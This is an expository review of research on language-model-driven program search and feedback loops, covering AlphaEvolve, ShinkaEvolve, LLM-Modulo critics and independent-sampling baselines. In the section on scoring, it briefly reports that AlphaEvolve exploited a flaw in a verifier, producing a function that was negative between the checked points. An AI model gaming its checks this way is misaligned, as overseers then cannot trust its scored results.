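FunSearch's model wrote only one short function, but AlphaEvolve's models can edit a whole file of up to several hundred lines. The prompt can include a description of the problem, equations, relevant papers, and earlier programs with their scores and outputs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Of the two general-purpose models it uses, Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many suggestions quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro makes fewer but better ones.

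The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the models may change, and writes a function that scores the results. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and prompts a model to propose specific replacements in the code. It then runs the edited program and stores it with its score.

Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch did not benefit from larger models but AlphaEvolve does. The prompts may explain the difference. FunSearch's prompts contained two versions of a short function and almost no description of the problem, which gave the model little opportunity to use mathematical knowledge.

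They also report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. One AlphaEvolve sample can test many more constructions, so the difference doesn't mean that its proposals are a thousand times better. A FunSearch program built one set of vectors. On most mathematical problems, an AlphaEvolve program is a search method that starts from the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, point out that one slow call to a language model can therefore start a search that tests millions of candidates with little computation. A thousand samples could then test billions of constructions, although the model would have proposed only a thousand search methods.

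### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices and improving kissing numbers. A kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

On both tasks, the team tested a version without evolution, in which the models received the same starting program every time, and one with no information about the problem in its prompts. On the matrix task, they also tried using only a small model, allowing changes to only one function, and switching off a feature that lets a model rewrite its own instructions. They ran each version three times. The team reports that every part they removed had significantly improved the results.

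The results for the small model and the prompts both support the view that a better proposer matters even with the same verifier, since information in a prompt can only help by making the model more likely to propose good programs. But these ablations can't measure how much people contributed, because every version used the same scoring function and starting program. FunSearch's developers had tried random edits, but the AlphaEvolve team did not, so the small model was the weakest proposer in AlphaEvolve's tests.

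### Cheap models and expensive ones

Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and measured the effect of model quality on one of them, an autocorrelation inequality. The task is to find a nonnegative function whose convolution with itself has the lowest possible peak relative to the square of the function's integral. The team ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token.

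The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but at those prices they cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much. The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. Each call leads to a program that runs for a fixed time, so the cheap model used about twice as much computing to run programs.

A much weaker model that needs twice as many calls has a handicap of one bit of selection, which is small. The handicap tended to be larger on harder problems, which fits what Snell and colleagues found with competition mathematics. When Georgiev's team looked for Nikodym sets, a type of finite geometric pattern, the weaker model never found the most elaborate constructions.

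However, some runs that used only stronger, more expensive models did worse than runs that also used a cheap one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a cheap model's ideas are worse on average but add variety.

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested *CodeEvolve*, an open system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems with two sets of models. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a downloadable coding model, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's reported result on this problem after about 900 model calls, which cost $6. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, it needed only about 400 calls, but they cost $35. Of the nine problems, Gemini gave the better result on five and Qwen on four.

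### Plain sampling for $20

The search methods in these systems have become complicated, and their developers rarely compare them with simple ones. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made that comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and a budget of $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system with dozens of adjustable settings.

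They tried two simple alternatives. Independent sampling gives a model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling begins with 20 independent programs. It then picks three at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch.

All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompts. The table shows four of the nine results, with AlphaEvolve's published results for comparison.

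| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

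Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and did worse on five. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and did worse on three. Both simple methods were also faster, taking 1 to 3 hours per problem compared with about 10 for ShinkaEvolve.

This is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra components add little at this budget, though they may still add something. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because the whole comparison already cost more than $70 per problem, and a second run could have changed several of the close results. However, they also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because it was not competitive under the default ones.

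Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, even though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Some of this success may come from a better model, since the simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro and AlphaEvolve used the older Gemini 2.0. Gemini 2.5's training data end in January 2025, before Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's results, so the data can't have included them.

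Gideoni and colleagues found similar results on other kinds of tasks. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per problem. They suggest that a strictly sequential search may follow a poor early idea for too long.

Another test was to design a scaffold, a fixed series of model calls, for answering competition mathematics questions. Independent sampling did as well as ShinkaEvolve, but at first every automatically designed scaffold did worse on new questions than the much simpler method of asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had scored each design on only about 90 answers, so the winners were partly lucky. Independent sampling found a competitive design once the team re-tested the most promising ones on more answers. In this test, the quality of the verifier mattered more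 than the search method.

### Where the search makes a difference

The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the clearest exception. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often try to write down an arrangement directly instead of extending known constructions, at least in their first answers. One would expect gradual improvement to help here, and removing evolution did make results worse in AlphaEvolve's own ablation.

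But evolution alone can't explain the gap of 155 spheres, because ShinkaEvolve also uses evolution and reached only 402. AlphaEvolve's budget, its prompts, or its practice of evolving search methods could each explain the gap. Novikov and colleagues say that all their record-breaking searches began with simple or random constructions, so AlphaEvolve did not simply start from the old record. Running the simple methods with AlphaEvolve's budget would show how much of the gap comes from the budget.

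Gradual improvement also worked better in machine-learning competitions. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 24 hours per competition and compared the simple methods with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two of ten competitions, while sequential sampling did so in six. Programs written in one attempt almost never ran, because the competition descriptions left out quirks in the data. Both simple methods therefore needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and repaired its program.

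CodeEvolve provides evidence that more elaborate search helps. Assumpção and colleagues used the Qwen model to compare their full system with two reduced versions. "Naive evolution" kept the basic loop of picking and varying programs but left out the added features, such as showing the model other good programs as inspiration and having a second model rewrite the prompts. "No evolution" repeated the original prompt. The full system did better on average than both. For packing 26 circles, naive evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. For 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result.

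These are averages over three runs, and the team was testing its own system. If the extra features halve the number of evaluations needed, a user without them could get the same result by running twice as many. That benefit is useful, but far smaller than the difference between a language model and random edits in FunSearch. The result for 32 circles suggests a larger benefit, unless naive evolution would also have matched it with more time.

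The value of a good search method may depend on the model. With the Qwen model, the radii in ShinkaEvolve's best packing of 26 circles in three runs added up to 2.616, while CodeEvolve reached 2.636. ShinkaEvolve also reached 2.636 with Gemini 2.5 in the other team's experiment. So CodeEvolve's search method may have been necessary with Qwen, the weaker model, while Gemini did well with either system. But the two experiments used different settings and budgets, and nobody has varied both the model and the search method in one study.

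### Does the model learn from the scores or from the examples?

In an evolutionary search, the system uses the verifier's scores to choose which earlier programs to show the model, and it usually includes those scores in the prompt. The model could compare the programs and their scores to work out what makes a program good. It could also ignore the scores and write something similar to the good programs it sees.

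In *DeltaEvolve*, Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) separated the effect of choosing programs by score from the effect of showing the model the scores. They used five tasks, including packing hexagons and fitting formulas to data. In one version, the system chose the best programs but hid their scores from the model. In the other, the model saw the scores, but the system chose programs at random from all those produced so far.

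Hiding the scores changed the final result by less than 3% on every task, and slightly improved it on one. Choosing programs at random lowered the result by 9% to 46%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model learns from the patterns in the selected programs. They argue that a score shows how good a program is but not why.

The system therefore still needed the scores, but it could use them without the model's help. This fits the view that selection accounts for much of the success, because a model that only imitates good examples can make progress as long as something else keeps picking them.

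However, the random version may have failed simply because a system that picks programs at random often goes back to a poor one and loses the progress it has made. To test whether a model can learn from scores, researchers would have to let it keep editing the best program and change only the other examples. Jiang and colleagues also used small reasoning models from OpenAI, GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, and a stronger model might learn more from the scores.

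The sequential method of Gideoni and colleagues also chooses examples at random, yet it did well. This seems to contradict the *DeltaEvolve* result, but differences between the methods could explain it. The sequential method asks for a complete new program each time, excludes examples that failed to run, looks only at the previous round, and restarts regularly. It also used a stronger model, which may have depended less on good examples. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered.

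### Changing the problem instead of the search

Gideoni and colleagues found that changing the mathematics had the largest effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and the product of these two distances can't be smaller than some constant. Any suitable function gives an upper limit on the constant, so the task is to find a function with a small product.

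Mathematicians had already obtained a limit of 0.3523 with functions made from four terms of a particular type, which left only three numbers to choose. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods searched for those numbers, and all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the limit nearly 20 times as much as the earlier searches had.

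The team also deliberately made other problems harder. When they capped the radius of each circle in the packing problem at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. When they limited the functions in Erdős's minimum overlap problem to ten steps, all three stopped at 0.3824, worse than the best known value of 0.3809. In both cases, every method reached the limit set by the search space that people had chosen.

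These examples may understate how much the choice of search method matters in general. Almost any competent optimizer will find the best values for three numbers, so the methods could not differ much in their results. The kissing number problem has a far larger search space, and results there ranged from 402 to 593. A better formulation raises the limit on what a search can find, but how close the results come to that limit still depends on the search method.

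People also decide how to score the candidates. Georgiev and colleagues describe a problem in which the aim is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but it does not change as two cylinders move closer together until they meet. A score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful because it rewarded partial progress. In other experiments, AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring. For example, if a function must never be negative but the verifier checks it only at a finite set of points, a program can get a high score with a function that is negative between those points.

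A good formulation can also rule out harmful candidates. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the program that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. The models could change only the formula that ranks the machines. A separate system had already decided which machines were free and able to run each job, so even a bad formula could not assign a job to an unsuitable machine. Novikov and colleagues report that the new formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average.

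### Hints from experts

A user can also put knowledge into the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem gives the best known total, recommends circles of different sizes, suggests how to use the corners and edges of the square, and names a suitable optimization package. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a plain description of the task. It found the best known packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them.

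With so few runs, the result could be luck. If the hints had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would still be a one in five chance that all three runs with hints succeeded. The result is more believable because Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better for users who were experts in the problem than for users who were not.

One of their examples shows how little a hint needs to contain. They were looking for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a q × q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points roughly proportional to q log q. The team then told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets,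 and eventually several that left out about q^1.5 points. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of about 94,000.

The hint contained no construction, so the model must have supplied that itself. Mathematicians had already published sets of this size, and the formula may have led the model to something it had seen in training. It may also have kept the model from settling for a weaker approach. Either way, one line of text made good proposals far more probable, though the model and verifier stayed the same.

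Hints that help one system can harm another. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to the two simple methods, both found worse packings than they had without it. The team suspects that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct their own system's common mistakes. A different kind of help did work in an earlier version of the study, where independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best result with 1,000 samples after the team gave the model a function that calculates the largest possible radii exactly.

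*What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tested several sources of knowledge on 49 software-tuning tasks, such as choosing settings for a database. Each method could measure the results of only 24 configurations. In most versions, the language model saw four measured examples and proposed four more configurations, and an ordinary optimization program chose the remaining 16. Using a model to give a conventional search a good start is called a warm start.

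Adding documentation or the model's own rules to the prompt worked no better than showing the model the examples alone. Results improved when the model also checked each proposal against its rules and revised any that broke them, so a model can evidently state a sensible rule and then make a proposal that breaks it. The version with this check was in the best-performing group on 44 of the 49 tasks, and its model calls cost only half a cent per trial.

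Srinivasan and Menzies also had human experts correct the model's rules on eight tasks. With these corrections, the method was in the best-performing group on seven tasks, but so was EZR, a simple optimizer that uses no language model. On these eight tasks, neither the model nor the experts added much to a good conventional search. The self-checking version had a clearer advantage across all 49 tasks, where it was in the best group on 39 and EZR on 32 in a comparison that included another method based on language models.

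Estimates of how much human work AlphaEvolve needs differ widely. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months learning which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions. The two accounts may describe different things, since a single experiment can be quick to prepare even if it takes many experiments to learn what to ask for. Georgiev and colleagues also had unusually good advice, as one of them is the mathematician Terence Tao. He and Javier Gómez-Serrano had suggested most of the open problems on which the original AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and had advised its developers on how to formulate them.

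### Elliptic curves of high rank

A race in 2026 to find unusual elliptic curves shows the same mixture of contributions on a larger scale. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians study the points on the curve where x and y are both fractions. Drawing lines through known points produces all the others from a few starting points, and the rank is the number of independent starting points needed. A curve has infinitely many of these points if its rank is at least 1, and finitely many otherwise. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

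In 2006 Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve* (2024) explains that both came from the same geometric surface, which can be cut into a family of elliptic curves. A typical curve in the family is guaranteed to have 17 independent points. A computer then searches for curves with more, and on the 2024 record curve it found another 12. As with FunSearch's skeleton, the structure people built supplied more than half of the result before the search began.

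Claude then broke the record twice within days. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* lists a curve of rank at least 30, dated August 20, 2026, and one of rank at least 31, dated August 23. It credits both to an internal Anthropic model, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell. Bischoff, in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that the prompt was relatively simple, but that Alpöge and Howell both knew a great deal about elliptic curves.

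By November, researchers had found three curves of rank at least 32. Elkies, Klagsbrun and the amateur number theorist Samuel Li found two, and a University of Sydney team found the third. Checking such a record is much easier than finding it. University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the equation of one curve with 32 independent points, and a computer can verify that the points lie on the curve and that none follows from the others.

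Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from the technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves, so a curve of rank 32 is rarer than one in a billion billion, even in a search that started from carefully chosen surfaces. No language model could write out that many candidates, so ordinary programs must have sifted through them, much as they do inside AlphaEvolve.

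The technique alone can't explain the new records, because it had been available for 20 years and had raised the rank only once since its first success. After people began using AI in the search, the record rose by three in about three months. The models may have written faster search programs or chosen better places to look. But a public leaderboard had also opened in June, which probably attracted more people and computing power. Li also found several new surfaces that were as useful as the one Elkies had discovered.

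The mathematician Andrej Dujella told Quanta Magazine that AI now plays a real part in the search, but that a human built the geometric object behind the records. Lewis Combes, a member of the Sydney team, had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that someone had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. That did not happen, and he sees no sign of such a method.

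## Does a critic's feedback improve the model's plans, or only give it more guesses?

An evolutionary search usually shows the model earlier programs and their scores, while a plan-critic loop gives it a description of what is wrong with its last answer. That description may contain knowledge the model lacks, which would raise its chance of getting the next answer right. But each round also gives the model another try, which raises the success rate by itself. Kambhampati asks whether a follow-up prompt adds knowledge of the problem or only urges the model to try again.

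### How LLM-Modulo works

In the LLM-Modulo framework of Kambhampati and colleagues, a set of critics checks each plan the model suggests. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action is possible when it occurs. Soft critics assess qualities such as style, and may themselves be language models. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt.

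A critic can simply reject the plan, name one fault, name every fault, or suggest a replacement for part of the plan. The controller can also vary the prompt to get a different kind of plan. People help define the domain and the problem, but they stay out of the loop so they can't steer the model to an answer they already know.

The hard critics guarantee that any plan the system returns is correct, but the model still has to propose that plan, so the opposing view is partly right. A result from Kambhampati and colleagues shows how much the model's role matters. With a plan validator and 15 rounds of feedback, a model solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks in a given order, but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names in the same problems.

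### Colouring graphs with GPT-4

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested whether feedback helps GPT-4 with graph colouring. The model must colour the points of a network, with at most a given number of colours, so that no two connected points share a colour. A program can check an answer by comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection. The team used 100 networks with 10 to 17 points and 24 connections on average, and allowed GPT-4 up to 15 retries.

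| Method | Networks solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One answer | 16 |
| Retries with GPT-4 as its own critic | 1 |
| Retries with a sound verifier | nearly 40 |
| 15 independent answers with a sound verifier | 40 |

In separate runs, the sound verifier reported only that the answer was wrong, named one clash, or listed every clash. The results were about the same.

In these three runs, the same verifier determined when to stop and the model had the same number of tries, so only the content of the message varied. Sampling independent answers also removed the failed attempts from the prompt, leaving only the extra tries. Since this did just as well, the extra tries are enough to explain the whole rise from 16 to 40.

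Self-criticism failed because GPT-4 did not stop when it had a correct answer. It produced a correct colouring at some point on 40 of the networks, but as critic it recognised none of these colourings. If a sound verifier had stopped the loop at those answers, the score would have been 40, even with GPT-4 still writing the criticism. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings.

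GPT-4 did act on the sound verifier's messages. When the message listed only one clash, the next answer removed it 94% of the time. But a typical point in these networks has three or four neighbours, so changing its colour to fix one clash can easily create another. A list of clashes shows where the current answer fails, but not how to colour the whole network.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because a score of 40 out of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points. The retries and the independent answers also differed in temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The retries ran at 0, where the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and the independent answers ran at 1.

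If GPT-4 had had a 16% chance of solving each network, 15 independent answers would have solved about 93 of them. They solved 40, so its chance on many networks must have been close to zero. Feedback didn't make up for that, since the feedback loops solved no more networks than the independent answers did.

### Scheduling trips and meetings

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same research group, tested LLM-Modulo on larger sets of problems. The models had ten rounds with critics that listed every fault. One task was to plan a trip to between three and ten cities in a fixed number of days, using only direct flights. On 1,600 of these trips, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.43% to 40%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 39.4% to 47%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 6.2% to 12.1%.

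On the 200 hardest trips, which had ten cities, GPT-4o went from 0 correct plans to 6 and Claude from 8 to 15. GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0, so none of its roughly 2,000 attempts was valid. All three models had the same critics, so the differences in their results must come from the models themselves.

On another task, finding a meeting time that suited everyone's calendar, GPT-4o-mini improved from 36.9% to 61.6% over ten rounds. The content of the feedback mattered here, as a bare rejection gave consistently worse results than a full list of faults. Naming only the first fault worked about as well as the full list.

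The structure of the two tasks probably explains much of the disagreement with the graph-colouring result. A calendar problem involves only one choice, the meeting time. If people work eight hours a day and meetings start on the hour or half hour, a one-hour meeting has 15 possible times a day, or 75 a week. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), which used the same collection of problems, left out the calendar task because a program can solve it by trying every possible time. A message about one person's appointment can rule out several times at once, and they stay ruled out whatever the model proposes next. In graph colouring, each repair changes which colours the neighbouring points can take.

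The loops also differed in how much history the prompt included. GPT-4's prompt included all its earlier attempts on a network, whereas GPT-4o-mini's normally included only its last answer, so it could repeat a time that the critic had already rejected. Gundawar and colleagues found that adding earlier rejected plans to the prompt helped, with little further gain beyond ten plans. Adding the criticism of those plans made no significant difference. A longer history may therefore help partly because the model avoids repeating guesses.

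More guesses helped GPT-4o-mini most of all. When the team asked for several meeting times in each prompt and followed up all of them, the model's success rate after ten rounds was 87.4%, compared with 61.6% for a single chain of revisions. The search also produced many more candidates, so the two methods didn't have equal budgets. The team didn't test independent samples.

On a third task, planning holidays within a budget, removing rejected hotels from the prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21% to 36%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. With this method, the model doesn't have to understand or remember the critic's feedback, because each rejection directly reduces the options it can choose from.

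### Is a revision better than a fresh sample?

After a failed attempt, a system can ask the model to revise its answer using feedback, or it can discard the attempt and draw a fresh sample from the original prompt. Feedback improves the model's proposals only if the revision is more likely to succeed than a fresh sample on the same problem. It is worth using only if revisions also do better than fresh samples for the same amount of compute. A revision tends to take more compute because the model has to read the failed attempt and the feedback.

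In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) give a formula for comparing methods under a large fixed budget. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the best method is the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − p)/c. Suppose a fresh sample costs one cent and succeeds 10% of the time. A revision that costs three cents must succeed more than 27% of the time to be the better choice, because three fresh samples cost the same and have a 27% chance of at least one success.

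Common measures of success don't make this comparison. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) points out that pass@k puts single answers at a disadvantage because it can count a long exchange as one sample. *CP-Agent* (2026) favours Refine@K, the share of problems solved within K tries when the model sees its earlier programs and the feedback on them. Refine@K is meant to reward correction instead of luck. But a later try can also succeed by luck, so Refine@K shows the value of feedback only when compared with the result of K independent samples.

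Even without that comparison, we can sometimes calculate the answer. For a given average success rate, independent sampling solves the most problems when all of them are equally hard. So if a single try succeeds with average probability p, k independent samples per problem should solve at most a share 1 − (1 − p)^k of the problems. If a loop with feedback solves more than that in k tries, its later tries must have had a better chance than fresh samples.

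Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested OpenAI's first reasoning models in the LLM-Modulo loop. o1-mini solved 96% of graph-colouring problems without a critic, compared with GPT-4's 16% on similar problems, so the team tested the loop on harder tasks. The table adds ceilings calculated from their figures and those of Gundawar and colleagues, counting the first answer and every round as a try.

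| Model and task | One try | With critics | Ceiling for independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trips | 3.4% | 40% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trips | 39.4% | 47% | over 99% |
| o1-preview, long Blocksworld plans | 23.6% | 98.2% | 88% |
| o1-preview, Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 66% |
| o1-preview, holidays | 10% | 65% | 69% |

Only GPT-4o on trip planning and o1-preview on Blocksworld beat the ceiling. The GPT-4o result is less certain because its single answers were generated at temperature 0 and may not represent what it would produce by sampling. One of the critics also checked only the answer's format, so part of the gain could come from better formatting.

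The Blocksworld result is strong evidence that feedback helped. The 110 problems needed plans of at least 20 steps, and o1-preview solved all but two of them within seven rounds. Even if bad luck had lowered its single-try score to 23.6% from a true rate of 32%, the ceiling for independent guesses would be only 95%. The difference is clearer when compared by cost. Single answers to all the problems cost $52, while the loop cost $139, enough to buy about 294 independent answers. At a success rate of 23.6%, those would solve at most about 70 of the 110 problems, compared with 108 for the loop.

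A score below the ceiling doesn't show whether feedback helped, because real problems are never equally hard. The holiday result is so close to its ceiling that feedback probably helped there too. But on ten-city trips, o1-preview reached only 15.5% after four rounds that cost $535. Valmeekam and colleagues could not find out how the model used the criticism, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning.

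On the calendar task, a cheap model with a critic matched a reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini reached 97% after 50 rounds with the critic, at a cost of $2.48, while o1-mini scored 94% without a critic, at a cost of $2.70.

### Small coding models copy their mistakes

Including a failed attempt in the prompt can hurt a small model's performance. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on 378 short programming tasks. Some retries were fresh samples. In others, the model saw its failed program along with either a notice that it was wrong or the input it failed on and the correct output.

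| Model size | Fresh samples | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The notice serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, so any benefit from the test output itself should appear as a difference between the last two columns. None of those differences was statistically significant. Test output seemed to improve the smallest model's score by 12 points compared with no retries, but it lowered the score by six points compared with fresh samples.

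Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. When the models were given a failed program, 33% to 68% of their next programs were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh samples. Asking the model to explain the fault before rewriting the program weakened this tendency, but it used at least 2.5 times as many tokens as fresh sampling and never did significantly better.

The harm was smaller for models with better first attempts. A DeepSeek model that solved 20% of the tasks on its first attempt lost 14 points when shown its failed program, while the largest Qwen model, which solved 71%, lost two. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better place to start. The comparison covers only six configurations, but it suggests why results with small models may not carry over to stronger ones.

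*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports similar behaviour in six small models that use software tools. After a command failed and the model received the error message, its most probable next command was an exact copy of the failed one in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed command in the prompt, regardless of the error message's content.

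Training can help a model use feedback better. In *MURPHY* (2025), reinforcement learning on exchanges that included test results raised the scores small models reached after three tries by up to about six percentage points.

### Coding agents that run their own tests

The evidence is mixed on whether agents built on stronger models gain much more from error messages. Dong and Shigida compared independent sampling with SWE-agent, a system that lets a model write, run and debug code in a terminal. They used 216 Codeforces problems and allowed $2 or 50 model calls per problem. Independent sampling solved more problems for the same money and for the same number of calls, with every model and at every level of difficulty.

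The agent's conversation grew with each step, which made later calls more expensive. On one problem the team studied closely, the cost rose roughly with the square of the number of calls. GPT-4.1 attributed 7% of the agent's failures to repeated small changes to the same wrong approach. The most common fault, an inefficient algorithm, accounted for 19%, and an error message about a slow program doesn't provide a faster method.

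The comparison favours sampling in one respect, because the contest judge checked every independently sampled program, whereas the agent debugged with its own tests before producing a solution. Dong and Shigida tried only one agent system, and they expect agents to do better in software engineering, where a model has to explore a large project before changing anything.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found little benefit from running code even in software engineering. They gave 200 GitHub issues from SWE-bench to Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.2. Forbidding the agents to run tests lowered the share of issues they resolved by only 1.25 percentage points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. In a stricter version, software blocked Claude Code's test commands, and the agent resolved 63 of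 100 issues instead of 67.

In most cases the agents made only one edit, so feedback had little to improve. The tests they chose were also a poor verifier. On the issues that Claude Code failed both with and without tests, its own tests had passed at least once in 81% of the cases where it ran any after editing. For Codex the figure was 100%. An agent whose tests pass has no reason to revise. The validator in the Blocksworld loop, by contrast, caught every faulty plan.

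Lin and colleagues didn't compare test feedback with fresh samples. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens without tests, so two attempts at each issue without tests would have used fewer tokens than one attempt with them. But someone would have needed a reliable way to pick the better attempt.

### When feedback contains part of the answer

Feedback helps more when the critic supplies information the model lacks. A bare rejection provides little information when the model usually fails. If 1% of its answers are correct, a rejection supplies about 0.014 bits. Naming the broken rule or giving the expected output can supply much more.

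Lee and colleagues compared revision with sampling on the holiday-planning task, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and up to 800 candidate plans per problem. A program scored each plan and described the rules it broke. With independent samples, the model solved 55.6% of the problems. With ten separate revision chains of up to 80 turns each, it solved almost 83%. Combining the feedback with evolutionary search raised the figure to 95.6%. In the revision chains, the model first analysed the faults as a critic and then rewrote the plan as its author, so each candidate took more computation than an independent sample. But the number of candidates was the same, so extra guesses can't explain the gain as they did in graph colouring.

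The gains can also be small with a strong model. In *VisualCoding* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to solve families of visual puzzles. Seeing the results and error messages from earlier programs raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 75.9% on one set of puzzles and from 46.0% to 46.6% on another, when the number of candidates was held the same.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 16 models and seven sets of tasks. The models had up to five tries, either independent or with feedback after each failure. Feedback often gave a higher success rate for the same money. The largest difference was on a set of 28 tasks that require reasoning about specialised knowledge. Independent tries solved at most about 14% of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback.

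Some of this feedback nearly gave the answer away. Test reports could include the expected output, and some critics were language models that could read the marking scheme. Yen and colleagues found that critics with the marking scheme tended to help models meet far more of the requirements they had missed. They consider this setup realistic because a person who uses an agent often knows what a good answer should look like. But a high score with feedback can reflect the critic's knowledge as much as the model's.

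Models also differ in how well they use the same kind of help. On a set of 40 programming tasks, the best and worst of four models were 11 percentage points apart with independent samples and 52 points apart when they saw details of the failed tests. On a set of tasks with complicated instructions, however, feedback narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 33 points to 7. Some models resubmitted the same answer. Others fixed every fault the critic named but broke a requirement that their previous answer had met, much as fixing one clash in graph colouring can create another.

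## Can the knowledge sit in the checker or solver instead?

Critics help most when they supply information that the model lacks. In some systems, a rule-based program does most of the solving, and the language model adds only what the program can't find. The strongest examples come from olympiad geometry, where some systems need no language model.

### AlphaGeometry's engine and its language model

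Google DeepMind built AlphaGeometry to prove theorems in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students.

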